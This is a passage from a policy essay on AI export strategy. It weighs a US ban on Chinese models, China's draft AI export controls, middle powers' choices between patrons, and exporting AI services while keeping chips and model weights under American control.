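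*Diffuse and Democratize* (Masoud 2026) draws on Jeffrey Ding to argue for more development finance, particularly where private lenders see too much risk. The US International Development Finance Corporation, the government's lender for projects in developing countries, had about $43.4 billion in total exposure in fiscal 2025. That could pay for many modest data centers in Africa but few projects on Qatar's scale. Masoud also makes an adoption-first argument that applies Ding's theory abroad in a way that Ding doesn't. Widespread AI use in Kenya raises Kenyan productivity, while America gains through sales and influence.

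### Chinese models in American companies

After Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, Washington considered banning Chinese models. In late November, American companies were still selling access to them.

A ban would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from cheap competition at home. It would also cost Moonshot the share of revenue it wants from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. But it would not win customers in Nairobi or stop Chinese laboratories from training models. Stopping distillation is more useful to a frontier-first strategist, because it affects how good the next Chinese model is.

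Someone who puts domestic diffusion first has the clearest reason to oppose a general ban. An American company that had to switch from Z.ai's model to Claude Fable 5 for software engineering could pay more than three times as much for almost the same success rate. Some companies would respond by using less AI.

Enforcement would be uneven too. The government can order Amazon to stop offering Kimi, but it would have trouble finding a copy on a company's own server. It would also have to decide whether Cursor's coding model, an American product built on Kimi K2.5, counts as Chinese. A restriction limited to military systems or power grids would avoid most of these problems, and supporters of all three views could accept it.

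### China's version of the choice

Beijing promotes open models abroad but has begun preparing to restrict them. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model on servers overseas. Foreigners could still use it through a website, an app or a programming interface.

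The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for other open-source exports. It therefore poses no threat to Qwen's existing users. But officials could still refuse even a simple license, so a future flagship model might need Beijing's approval before its maker could publish the weights. That would weaken Z.ai's sales pitch that nobody can take its AI away from customers.

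Releasing models for free suits a country that is behind and wants users, while controls suit one that expects to have something worth withholding. The draft would let Beijing switch from free release to controls without writing a new law. Beijing has limited scope to do so for now, because if it held back models that trail the American ones by months, many customers would buy from the United States.

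### Where the views agree, and where they conflict

Supporters of all three views want more American power plants and data centers, since training, exports and domestic use all need them. CSIS wants Congress to pay for more electricians, grid engineers and cooling specialists, a proposal that would also fit Ding's emphasis on ordinary technical skills.

The two views also agree on security. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* advocates making American AI the global default, but also calls for rigorous and consistent rules to keep chips and cloud computing from reaching adversaries. A stolen model would hurt both its maker's sales and the country's lead. Sales to close allies such as Britain and Japan also have broad support, though these deals are the least likely to need government help.

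The views conflict when chips are scarce, because a chip in Qatar can't also train a model in Texas or serve a hospital in Ohio. Ample supply would end that conflict, but it wouldn't settle the argument over selling chips to China. A chip that helps Moonshot train its next model narrows the American lead however many chips American laboratories have, so officials have to decide whether the sale is worth a smaller lead.

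### Countries that build neither chips nor frontier models

The policy analyst Anton Leicht, in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, describes three strategies that a great power might follow. They closely match the control, diffusion and leverage camps that Winter-Levy found. Under a military strategy, the power treats AI as a weapon and keeps it within a trusted circle. Under an economic strategy, it treats AI like oil and sells as much as possible. Under a mixed strategy, it sells AI with conditions attached, so that buyers become allies and its rival loses markets.

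Leicht focuses mainly on what this means for "middle powers", roughly the G20 without the United States and China. If both great powers choose the military strategy, a middle power has to join one side. It would need to supply something its patron can't do without and prove it can guard data centers and model weights. If both choose the economic strategy, it needs only enough income to buy what it wants, perhaps from data, minerals or good uses of AI in its own industries. He thinks this might be the most stable outcome.

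A middle power is in the hardest position if the United States restricts access to its best models while China sells AI cheaply to everyone. The country must either pay a high price to stay close to the frontier or accept weaker Chinese technology, and it may regret the cheaper choice if it turns out to need the best models for its defense. Poor countries have even less bargaining power.

Since Leicht wrote in July 2025, American policy has followed all three strategies at once. The "trusted partners" list after the June suspension fits the military strategy, the export menu fits the economic one, and the security conditions on Gulf purchases fit the mixed one. Governments such as Brazil's or Indonesia's therefore can't prepare for just one of them.

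But such countries can do more than choose between two patrons. Singapore's national model builds on Qwen, and South Korean developers build on both Chinese and American models. A country can run Chinese models on American chips as long as the gap between American and Chinese models is small. Leicht expects a wider gap to give the great powers more leverage, which would make this combination less attractive. The country is most vulnerable on chips, because China can't yet export many and Washington can block sales of American ones.

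### Selling services and keeping the means of training

A government can try to achieve both wide adoption abroad and leadership at the frontier by exporting finished AI services while keeping advanced chips and model weights under its own companies' control. A bank in São Paulo would buy answers from an American model, or applications on an American-run cloud, but wouldn't own anything it could use to train a competitor. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the Exports Program count cloud services run by American companies as exports. The November exemption for American companies fits this approach, as does China's draft, which makes an exception for access through apps and programming interfaces.

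This policy fails if customers fear a cut-off more than they value a better model. Suppose an American service is worth $5 million a year more to the bank than the best open model on its own servers, and costs $2 million more. The bank gains $3 million a year. If a cut-off would cost it $200 million because it needs 200 days to move, then

highest acceptable risk = $3 million ÷ $200 million = 1.5 percent a year

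If the bank could switch in two days and lose only $2 million, it would still gain from buying the American service even with a cut-off every year. So a service that customers can easily replace is easier to sell, but it gives Washington less leverage over them. If open models improved until the American service was worth only $2 million more than they were, the bank would have no reason to buy it, however small the risk of a cut-off.

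Customers may also object to American access to their data. France put its public Health Data Hub on Microsoft's cloud, then switched to a French provider after years of argument over the choice. IFP suggests building data centers inside the customer's country and using confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a chip works on it so that the operator can't read it. These measures would help prevent surveillance, but the operator could still turn the service off.

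A rival can use the answers from even a finished AI service to train its own model, a practice called distillation. American laboratories therefore have to detect and block customers who collect answers in bulk, which may inconvenience honest customers. Cloud computing is riskier still, because a customer can rent it for one purpose and use it for another. CSIS lists shell companies, false paperwork and disguised end users among the ways that restricted chips have reached China, and a buyer who hides its identity to get chips can also do so to rent computing power.

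The policy also needs rules that last longer than a customer's contract. Masoud wants multiyear funding authority and export rules that survive a change of president, because partners plan infrastructure over decades. The United States announced a national cap on American chips for Indonesia in January 2025, withdrew it that May, and imposed a license requirement in November 2026.
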